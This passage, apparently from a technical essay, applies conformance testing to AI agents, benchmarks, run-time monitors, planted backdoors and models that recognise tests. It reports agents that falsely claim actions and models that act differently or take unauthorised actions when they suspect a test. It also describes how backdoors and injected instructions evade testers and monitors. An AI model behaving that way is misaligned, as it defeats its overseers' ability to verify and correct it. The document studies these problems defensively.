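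The software belongs on the list because, as Mei and colleagues note, it can change a model's outputs even when the weights and settings stay the same. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) isolates this effect by running five open models on five inference engines, with a sixth as the reference, and comparing their results on four benchmarks.

An alarm from the monitor shouldn't count as a failed conformance test, because the changed model may meet the specification as well as the old one, or better. But the 3,000 clean runs tested the old model, so the developer has to repeat them.

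Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring of an average endpoint in their study would cost $0.52 a year. At that study's average prices, 3,000 new test runs that each read 2,000 tokens and write 500 would cost about $4. Judging the replies is the main expense. If a person needs one minute for each, 3,000 replies take 50 hours, and a bound ten times stricter requires 30,000 replies and 500 hours.

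How often a hosted model changes depends on the provider. Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days amount to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, although a short study of inexpensive endpoints may not be typical. At that rate, a system with five hosted models would have about twelve changes a year. Retesting all five parts after each change would take 3,000 hours of judging a year, while retesting only the assembled system would take 600.

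## An agent that must follow a refund procedure

Developers often connect a language model to tools, which are functions in ordinary software that the model can call by name. A customer-service agent built this way talks to customers and uses tools to look up orders or move money. Some of its duties are simple enough to draw as a transition system. To handle a refund, for example, it has to identify the customer, look up the order, check the refund rule, and then refund or decline. Suppose the rule allows refunds for 30 days after delivery.

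### The procedure and two tests

The agent has five inputs. The customer sends a *request*, and the tools reply that the customer is *found* or *unknown* and that the order is *recent* or *old*. The agent also has five outputs. Three are tool calls (*find customer*, *look up order* and *refund*), and two are messages to the customer: *decline*, and *confirm*, which announces that the money is on its way. To keep the model small, the refund tool always works and sends no reply. The latest event then determines what the agent may do next:

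| Latest event | Only output allowed next |
|---|---|
| None yet | Silence |
| Request | Find customer |
| Find customer | Silence |
| Found | Look up order |
| Unknown | Decline |
| Look up order | Silence |
| Recent | Refund |
| Old | Decline |
| Refund | Confirm |
| Confirm or decline | Silence |

The table has no entry for checking the rule, because the agent does this internally. A tester can only observe whether the next output fits the age of the order. The entry for an unknown customer is easy to forget, and without it ioco would allow the agent to refund such a customer.

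The tester plays both the customer and the tools, and so decides whether the order is old. Tretmans's procedure produces these two tests, among others:

- Old order: send the request, wait for *find customer*, reply *found*, wait for *look up order*, reply *old*, wait for *decline*, and wait for silence.
- Recent order: do the same up to *look up order*, then reply *recent*, wait for *refund*, wait for *confirm*, and wait for silence.

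A good and a bad agent might produce these transcripts, which are the same up to the order lookup:

| Point in the test | Allowed | Good agent | Bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After *old* | Decline | Writes that the 30 days are over | Calls the refund tool: fail |
| After that | Silence | Stays silent: pass | |
| After *recent* | Refund | Calls the refund tool | Writes that the money is on its way: fail |
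| After that | Confirm | Writes that the money is on its way | |
| After that | Silence | Stays silent: pass | |

The two tests don't yet prove much about the good agent. Neither includes an unknown customer. The agent might still refund the next old order, so the tester needs to repeat the tests many times, as with any hosted model.

### Turning sentences into labels

A few lines of code can detect the bad agent's first mistake, because it appears in the log of tool calls. The second mistake is a sentence, so to detect it somebody has to decide that the sentence counts as *confirm*.

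Tool calls are easy to label because the software accepts only tool names from a fixed list. The retail part of τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 15 tools, seven of which change data according to *CAST* (2026). The details of a call can still vary without limit, since a refund can be for any amount. To handle this, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo apply a fixed set of yes-or-no checks to each call in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), such as whether the amount is above a limit. With n checks there are at most 2ⁿ labels.

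The list of tools can also go out of date. *ToolContractGate* (2026) describes how a tool's required fields or declared side effects may change after an operator approves its name. It proposes comparing every request with the approved version. This comparison can't detect a tool whose behavior changes while its description stays the same. The label *refund* would then no longer mean what it meant when the engineer wrote the specification.

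For free text, the tester needs an adapter, a program that maps each message to a label or ignores it as small talk. The adapter also turns the label *request* into a sentence, which is only one of many ways to ask for a refund. A keyword search would make a poor adapter because "I can't confirm your refund" contains the same words as a confirmation, so testers often use another language model.

Errors in the adapter cause false verdicts. If the adapter labels a polite refusal as *confirm*, a correct agent fails. A faulty agent can pass if it declines the refund but then promises the money anyway, and the adapter ignores the promise.

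Even a fairly accurate adapter can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks the procedure in 1% of 10,000 runs, and the adapter catches 95% of these violations but also wrongly flags 2% of the correct runs. The tester sees 95 real violations and 198 false ones. Even a perfect agent would appear to fail in 2% of its runs, so the tester could not use the raw verdicts to show that an agent's failure rate is below 0.1%.

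### A language model as the tester

*On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (Salva and Taguelmimt, 2025) studies such errors with the roles reversed. The device is an ordinary website, and the tester is a language model that follows written instructions. In one test, the model opens a university's website, clicks two links and checks that the page has links containing the word "ARTEMIS".

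For each click, their program also checks whether the page changed as intended and whether it now contains what the next step needs. If either check fails, the verdict is "inconclusive" instead of "fail". The program uses fixed formulas where it can and a language model otherwise.

Salva and Taguelmimt define soundness with ioco. Every test that relies on a language model is unsound by this definition, because the model may mistakenly fail a conforming website. They therefore propose a weaker standard, under which a test may reject a conforming website only rarely. To meet it, a model must perform each kind of task correctly more than 93.32% of the time, a threshold they take from industrial quality control.

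Eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters were each tested 20 times on each of 45 cases. Only the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, met the threshold, with average accuracies of at least 98% for clicking, judging whether a page was ready and checking the final claims. Qwen 3 14B scored 98% on readiness but only 84% on the final claims and 78% on clicking.

Some errors came from ambiguous instructions. When a test required the word "Course" to be present four times, some models took this to mean exactly four and others at least four, and the same model could change its interpretation between runs. In other cases, a model reported that a click had succeeded when it had gone wrong, so the next check ran on the wrong page and the website failed it. Salva and Taguelmimt also show that two errors can hide each other when a model lands on the wrong page and then wrongly accepts it.

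The threshold is lenient for long tests. If errors are independent, a model with 93.32% accuracy per step completes ten steps without an error half the time, and one with 98% accuracy does so 82% of the time. Some of these errors would lead to an inconclusive verdict, which is less harmful than a false one. The study also provides little evidence about missed faults, since none of its five websites had deliberate faults. It covers only models that can run on a local server, and larger hosted models may do better.

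### Succeeding in every trial

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures how reliably agents handle such requests. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools and a written policy. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the correct final state.

A company needs an agent that succeeds every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that k trials of the same task all succeed. If c of n trials succeed, the estimate for that task is:

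pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The benchmark averages the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or 21%. The similarly named pass@k is much easier to score well on, since it requires only one success in k trials.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail domain was below 25%. Models have since improved so much that the older domains hardly challenge them. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the telecom domain of τ²-bench, the successor benchmark.

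Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, then added a harder banking domain, in which the agent has to find the relevant procedures among 698 documents. The average task needs information from 18.6 of them. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* gives these best results:

| Date | Model | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

More capable models have come out since May, but a newer model isn't always better at following rules. *ContractBench* (2026) tested whether agents respect the expiry times of data they get from tools and copy the data exactly. Successive versions of GPT scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%.

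A correct database doesn't prove that the agent followed the procedure. An agent that refunds the right order without identifying the customer gets full marks on τ-bench but would fail the ioco tests. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports violations in 27% to 78% of the successes of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, including false statements about the policy and claims of actions that the agent never took. When only successes without violations were counted, pass^4 fell from 18–58% to 2–24%. GPT-5 was the judge, so these figures include the adapter's errors too, although Cao and colleagues also analysed 131 cases by hand.

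Xiao and colleagues checked only 37 rules that a program can decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, so they didn't need a language-model judge. Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four trials for 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain, but its clean pass^4, the share of tasks where all four trials also followed every rule, was zero. Almost all of this difference comes from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the clean pass^4 rises to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. Claude 3.7 therefore looks fairly reliable or completely unreliable depending on whether the specification includes a rule about message format.

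Mistakes in the specification also produce false verdicts. According to the Princeton leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictions in the policy.

### Contracts between agents

A company may divide the refund procedure among several agents. It then needs to know whether agents that pass alone will work together. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, gives each agent a contract with four parts: preconditions, conditions that must hold throughout, limits on its authority (such as a cap on refunds), and recovery actions for minor violations. When agent A hands its result to agent B, the pair meets the combined contract if each agent meets its own and four conditions hold:

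- A's result has a form that B accepts.
- The state in which A finishes satisfies B's preconditions.
- A's limits allow no action that B's limits forbid.
- After any recovery action by A, B's preconditions still hold.

As with mutual acceptance, the engineer can check most of this from the specifications. But the conditions cover only the handover in one direction, whereas mutual acceptance covers every message either part may send at any time. For example, an identity agent might discover that an account is stolen after handing the case to the refund agent, much as the sensor's beep came after the car had started to park. Bhardwaj's chain has no step for that warning, so the theorem can't show whether the refund agent would handle it.

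The third condition also excludes sensible designs. For example, the refund agent might pass the case to an email agent that must never move money. The theorem doesn't apply here because the first agent's limits allow refunds and the second's forbid them, although a careful company would want this separation.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on the chain's probability of success. If B's success doesn't depend on what happened inside A, the bound is the product of the separate probabilities. For five agents that each succeed 95% of the time, with four handovers that each work 98% of the time, the bound is 71%. In live sessions with seven models, compliance with the strict rules was between 88% and 100%. The 50 benchmark scenarios on composition used prepared traces of a loan-processing system and no live models, so they test the checking software rather than how real agents behave together.

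Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the independence assumption in 18,000 runs of two-agent systems and found it clearly false. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the runs in which either did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened this association, but choosing one from a different company made no significant further difference.

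Whether this is dangerous depends on the design. Suppose two agents each succeed 61% of the time, a rate measured in the study, and fail together as often as the same-model pairs did:

| Result | If failures were independent | With the measured association |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 37% | About 59% |
| Both agents fail | 15% | About 37% |

When both agents in a chain must succeed, multiplying their success rates gives a cautious estimate of the chain's success rate. This calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, that assumption makes the system look far safer than it is. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the refund agent would miss nearly all of its errors.

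Bhardwaj and colleagues replace the assumption with measurements of how often agents succeed together, and calculate the lowest reliability consistent with them. For a four-stage system, measuring single agents and pairs guaranteed a reliability of only 24.6%, and adding triples raised this to 41.2%. The result holds only for the models and the mix of tasks tested, so replacing one model invalidates the certificate for the whole chain, whereas a proof of mutual acceptance would still hold.

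*Agent Contracts* (2026) limits the resources an agent may use and ensures that subagents stay within the budget of the agent that delegated to them. These limits are easy to combine because resource use adds up, but they don't stop an agent from refunding the wrong customer, which uses few resources. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that, in the classical theory, a guarantee becomes empty once one of its assumptions fails. Unspecified inputs cause the same problem in ioco.

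### Blocking the wrong tool call

An engineer can also enforce the procedure while the agent is working. Xiao and colleagues translate each rule into a finite automaton that reads the agent's tool calls before they take effect. In their example, the agent needs approval before a refund and may refund at most $42. If it has approval but tries to refund $50, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent.

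They compared this with three alternatives on 280 customer-service tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| Automaton checks each call | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while the automaton still blocked 98%. But the rules can be incomplete. On recorded runs from 23 models, they caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs, and no rule covered most of the runs they missed.

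*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further and proves that a system with checked tool calls keeps its contract at every moment, whatever calls the agent requests. Like the safety proof for TaxiNet's monitor, this proof would hold even for a model that made random requests. It also depends on assumptions about everything else that can change the system's state, including events outside the agent's control.

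None of these proposals computes a quotient, but the definitions suggest what one would look like. Suppose an ordinary program blocks every refund that the procedure doesn't allow at that moment. If the engineer treats this program as the known part and divides the refund procedure by it, the quotient lets the agent request refunds even when the procedure forbids them, because the program will block them. The agent still must not fall silent after a recent order or announce a refund that never happened.

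The blocking program therefore removes the requirements that are easiest to test and leaves those that need the adapter. Xiao and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested their monitor on attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. In 82% of the attacks the monitor missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks worked entirely through the agent's written reply.

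### Which duties fit a specification

Xiao and colleagues argue that an agent affects the outside world only through its tool calls, so rules about those calls cover the irreversible harms. Companies have already written down many of these rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents a tool that extracts checkable rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. It found, for example, agents that did a calculation themselves when their instructions required a calculator.

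A specification doesn't have to prescribe every step. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts that accept a class of outcomes, including a justified refusal to decide or a transfer to a person. In ioco terms, the specification allows several outputs after the same trace. An agent that transfers every customer to a person would therefore conform, like the tea machine that serves nothing.

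The argument against relying on such procedures is that they miss most of what makes work good. In the banking domain, the rules are scattered over hundreds of documents and affect one another, though an engineer could in principle combine them into one model. Open-ended work is harder to model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. A transition system could require an agent to gather data, write a report and deliver it, but a good report and a useless one would produce the same trace.

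Both views seem right about different requirements. Nobody can write a transition system for a good report, but an engineer can specify which systems the agent may access while preparing it. OpenAI tests such a limit by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and checking whether they go beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A specification of that limit would forbid any action on unauthorised targets and allow everything else.

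## Components that pass the tests and still fail: planted backdoors and models that recognise a test

GPT-6 Astra's clean record on unauthorised targets is reassuring only if the model acts in real use as it did in the tests. A component can fail to do so if its maker has built in a fault that testers can't find, or if it behaves differently when something in its input suggests a test.

### A fault that only its maker can trigger

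*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company wants to sell approvals on the side, so it delivers a network with a backdoor and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change a loan application slightly and get whichever decision they want. On other applications, the network decides as an honestly trained one would.

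Their two main theorems limit what the bank can find out with any efficient tester, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

| | Tester with query access | Tester with full access |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester sees | Inputs and outputs | Weights, architecture and training data |
| Networks covered | Classifiers from any training procedure | Networks with one hidden layer of random features |
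| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices are hard |
| What the tester can't do | Find an input on which the altered and original networks differ | Tell whether the network has a backdoor |
| Does one captured trigger reveal others? | No | Yes |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them. The proof for query access uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two networks differ.

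Having the weights would not make forgery easier, but an inspector who had them might notice the mechanism, because this construction isn't designed to hide it. The second theorem's construction does hide it, but only in a simple kind of network, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe that result as a proof of concept. The theorems mean that a bank with no reason to trust the company can't rule out a backdoor by testing, though they don't show that any network now in use has one.

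### A failing test that nobody can select

Tretmans's test set is exhaustive, so it includes a test that exposes the backdoor, provided the specification forbids the decision that the key produces. The loan network has no memory and therefore only one effective state, so testing every possible application would be a finite complete suite. The bank could not run that suite, because there are about 10²⁴¹ possible applications if each takes up 100 bytes.

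If the assumption about one-way functions holds, no efficient procedure can choose a few thousand test inputs that would be enough, even if it chooses each one based on all the earlier answers. Limiting the number of states doesn't help, because the difficulty comes entirely from the number of possible inputs.

The bank's tests can still find ordinary faults. If the bank finds an application that the network gets wrong, the original network would almost certainly have got it wrong too. Running 3,000 ordinary applications without a failure also still bounds the failure rate on such applications at about 0.1%, since hardly any of them trigger the backdoor. But this bound does not apply to applications from people who pay the company for an approval, because those applications are not a random sample.

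The theorem also applies to tests for adversarial inputs, such as altered images. A trainer can produce a network that gives a wrong answer on some slightly altered version of every input, and no efficient tester can distinguish it from a network without this flaw.

An attacker who can only add wrongly labelled examples to the training data is much weaker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that if training on labelled examples teaches a network to recognise a trigger, then a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too. Poisoning can't plant a trigger that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together for a learnable trigger, and both stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard one. The result assumes that the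 defender can inspect the model and already has representative examples of the trigger, but a tester may well have no such examples before the first incident.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that remove a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

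Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a wrapper picks a random number u and uses P for each step of this calculation:

(x + u) + (y − u)

All three steps are correct about 0.85³ = 61% of the time, so the majority answer over many runs is almost certainly right. This holds even if somebody has tampered with P's answer to x + y, because P never receives the original question.

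Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to trained models, again with only query access. They prove that the cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The proofs require the correct answers to be close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, or to belong to a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. This assumption is about the task, not the model, so the customer doesn't have to trust the supplier.

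An older defence adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's outputs. The 2022 paper on backdoors proves that this works as long as the backdoor needs only changes much smaller than the noise. Averaging gives no protection if a malicious trainer has corrupted the answers to all nearby inputs. The newer methods avoid this problem by querying the model on random ordinary inputs, where most of its answers are correct.

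An engineer could treat the wrapper and the model as one component for conformance testing. But nobody has shown that "this picture contains a person" or "this is an acceptable reply to a customer" has the required structure, so the obstacle sensor and the refund agent are still unprotected.

### When the input gives the test away

A component can pass its tests and fail in use even if nobody trained it maliciously. Suppose the test customers for the refund agent all have order numbers that begin with 000, which real order numbers never do. If the agent declines refunds for old orders only when the number begins with 000, it passes every test but grants those refunds to real customers.

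The definitions in ioco still apply to this agent. The order number is part of the customer's request, so it is part of the trace. The tester has tried old orders with test numbers, but never an old order with a real number. In that untested case the agent gives a refund, but the specification allows only *decline*, so the agent does not conform. It still satisfies the test hypothesis, because it is an ordinary transition system that stores one extra fact. Each "pass" verdict was correct for the trace it covered, and the mistake was to generalise from those traces to the rest.

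The adapter that turns messages into labels may hide this by giving both kinds of request the label *request*. The agent then looks nondeterministic because it sometimes declines and sometimes refunds after the same sequence of labels. The usual assumption that enough repetitions will show every outcome fails here because every repetition contains a test number.

The tester can easily change the order numbers once somebody notices them. A language model may respond to many subtler cues, such as an implausibly tidy scenario, and nobody has a list of these cues.

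### How often models recognise a test

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) documents cases where a model recognised the benchmark it was working on. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that, according to a research lab, Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

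A model's ability to recognise a test is hard to measure. One method is to show the model transcripts of tests and of real use and ask which are which. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the choice of model used to write the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the results and could change the ranking of the models tested. A question that worked well for one model could also do little better than chance on another.

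Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions. Mythos 5.1 and earlier models said at similar rates that they might be in a test. In training environments related to alignment, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in around 5% of cases by the end of training. Anthropic also warns that flaws in its simulated computers can reveal to the model that it is being tested, and the model may then behave differently than in real use.

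A model may recognise a test without its output showing this. Anthropic looked for such cases with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. It applied the tool mostly to an early version of Mythos 5.1 and to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. In some cases the model internally treated the situation as a test, didn't mention this, and behaved well. In others it treated the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be in use.

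The next version, released in November, showed more of this. As cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Mythos 5.2's system card gives the share of audit transcripts in which internal signs of test awareness were connected to something the model did:

| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
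| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap for a certifier, who can't correct a failure rate measured in tests without knowing which way to correct it.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable situations in production. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. The success rate moved substantially in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and substantially in the other when it was incorrect.

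peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used an artificial task with a tempting shortcut and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may be compatible with OpenAI's, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

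Under ioco, the added line is another input, so the 34% and 7% figures belong to different traces. A tester who always included the line would get a bound that doesn't apply to customers, who never send it.

### What behaviour alone can identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the problem into a theorem. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The theorem has three assumptions:

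1. The evaluator observes only a finite set of histories.
2. Policies may depend on a signal that is correlated with being evaluated.
3. Two different policies exist that agree on all the tested histories and differ on others.

If two policies agree on every history that a behavioural test covers, they produce each possible test result with the same probability, so no way of scoring the results can tell them apart.

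The first assumption always holds in practice, and the measurements above support the second. The third already contains most of the conclusion. The proof doesn't really need the second assumption, since it applies equally to the tea machine that waits for a thousand coins and recognises nothing. The signal still matters because it explains how a fault could be absent from all the tests and yet common in use.

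Santos-Grueiro compares the result with conformance testing and says that it is not a universal impossibility theorem. A complete test suite is one way around it, because the suite limits the class of devices, and the third assumption then fails for the comparison that matters. Such a limit is hard to justify for a language model. Ordinary fine-tuning of a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, produced a model that complied when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when the prompt only implied one. This proves that such policies are possible, but not that they arise by accident.

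A second result in the same paper is more useful to an engineer. Let V be the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any set of actions, and let I be the information that the model's input carries about which of the two it is in. If tests and use are equally likely beforehand, then:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

If I is 0.005 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), behaviour in tests and in use can differ by at most 10 percentage points. To keep the difference below 0.1 points, as a failure bound of 0.1% would require, I must be no more than 0.0000005. Making tests slightly more realistic therefore guarantees very little, but if the inputs have exactly the same distribution in tests and in use, I is zero and the behaviour can't differ.

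### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access lets them read the model's weights and internal activity and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, documentation and results of internal tests. Black-box access allows only four of the techniques listed in the paper: test sets, manual attacks and two kinds of automated attack.

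Casper and colleagues describe several limits of black-box audits. There are far too many inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they easily miss backdoors and other rare failures. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. For example, they may be unable to tell whether a model declined a request or a filter blocked it, which matters if somebody later removes the filter. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. To protect trade secrets, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it.

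*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box audits. It calls query access the minimum for an informative audit and notes that such access works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper's position, since a minimum need not be enough. But the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured contradicts the paper's claim that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice.

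Deeper access also has limits. The second backdoor theorem applies even to testers who can read every weight. Anthropic's tool found unspoken test awareness that a black-box tester would have missed, but it can't show that a model has none. Evidence about training may help where inspection fails. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) suggests having the trainer prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers it didn't choose. This suits a customer who only rents computing power, but it is much harder to arrange when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise.

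### Narrow inputs and run-time monitors

An engineer can sometimes guard against both backdoors and test recognition by restricting a component's inputs so that a tester can try them all. Suppose a small feed-forward network decides which refunds a person should review, and ordinary code gives it only twenty yes-or-no facts about each order. It has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible inputs, which a tester can try in under 18 minutes at a thousand tests per second. If the network keeps no memory and its outputs aren't random, neither a backdoor nor a cue that reveals a test can make it respond to an input differently in use than it did in testing.

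However, the network can use only what the code extracts. This may be acceptable for sorting refunds, but the obstacle sensor needs the whole image and the refund agent needs the customer's own words.

A run-time monitor works with rich inputs too. The safety proof for TaxiNet's monitor holds for any sequence of estimates, so it covers a network that has a backdoor or recognises tests. Similarly, a program that blocks refunds for old orders will block them whatever the order number. Monitoring also covers traces that the tester never produced. An engineer can record these traces in real use and compare them with the specification, and a forbidden output counts as a failure just as it would in a test.

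The monitor protects only against behaviour it can check. Someone with the key to a backdoor could still make the loan network reject an honest customer if the specification allows either decision.
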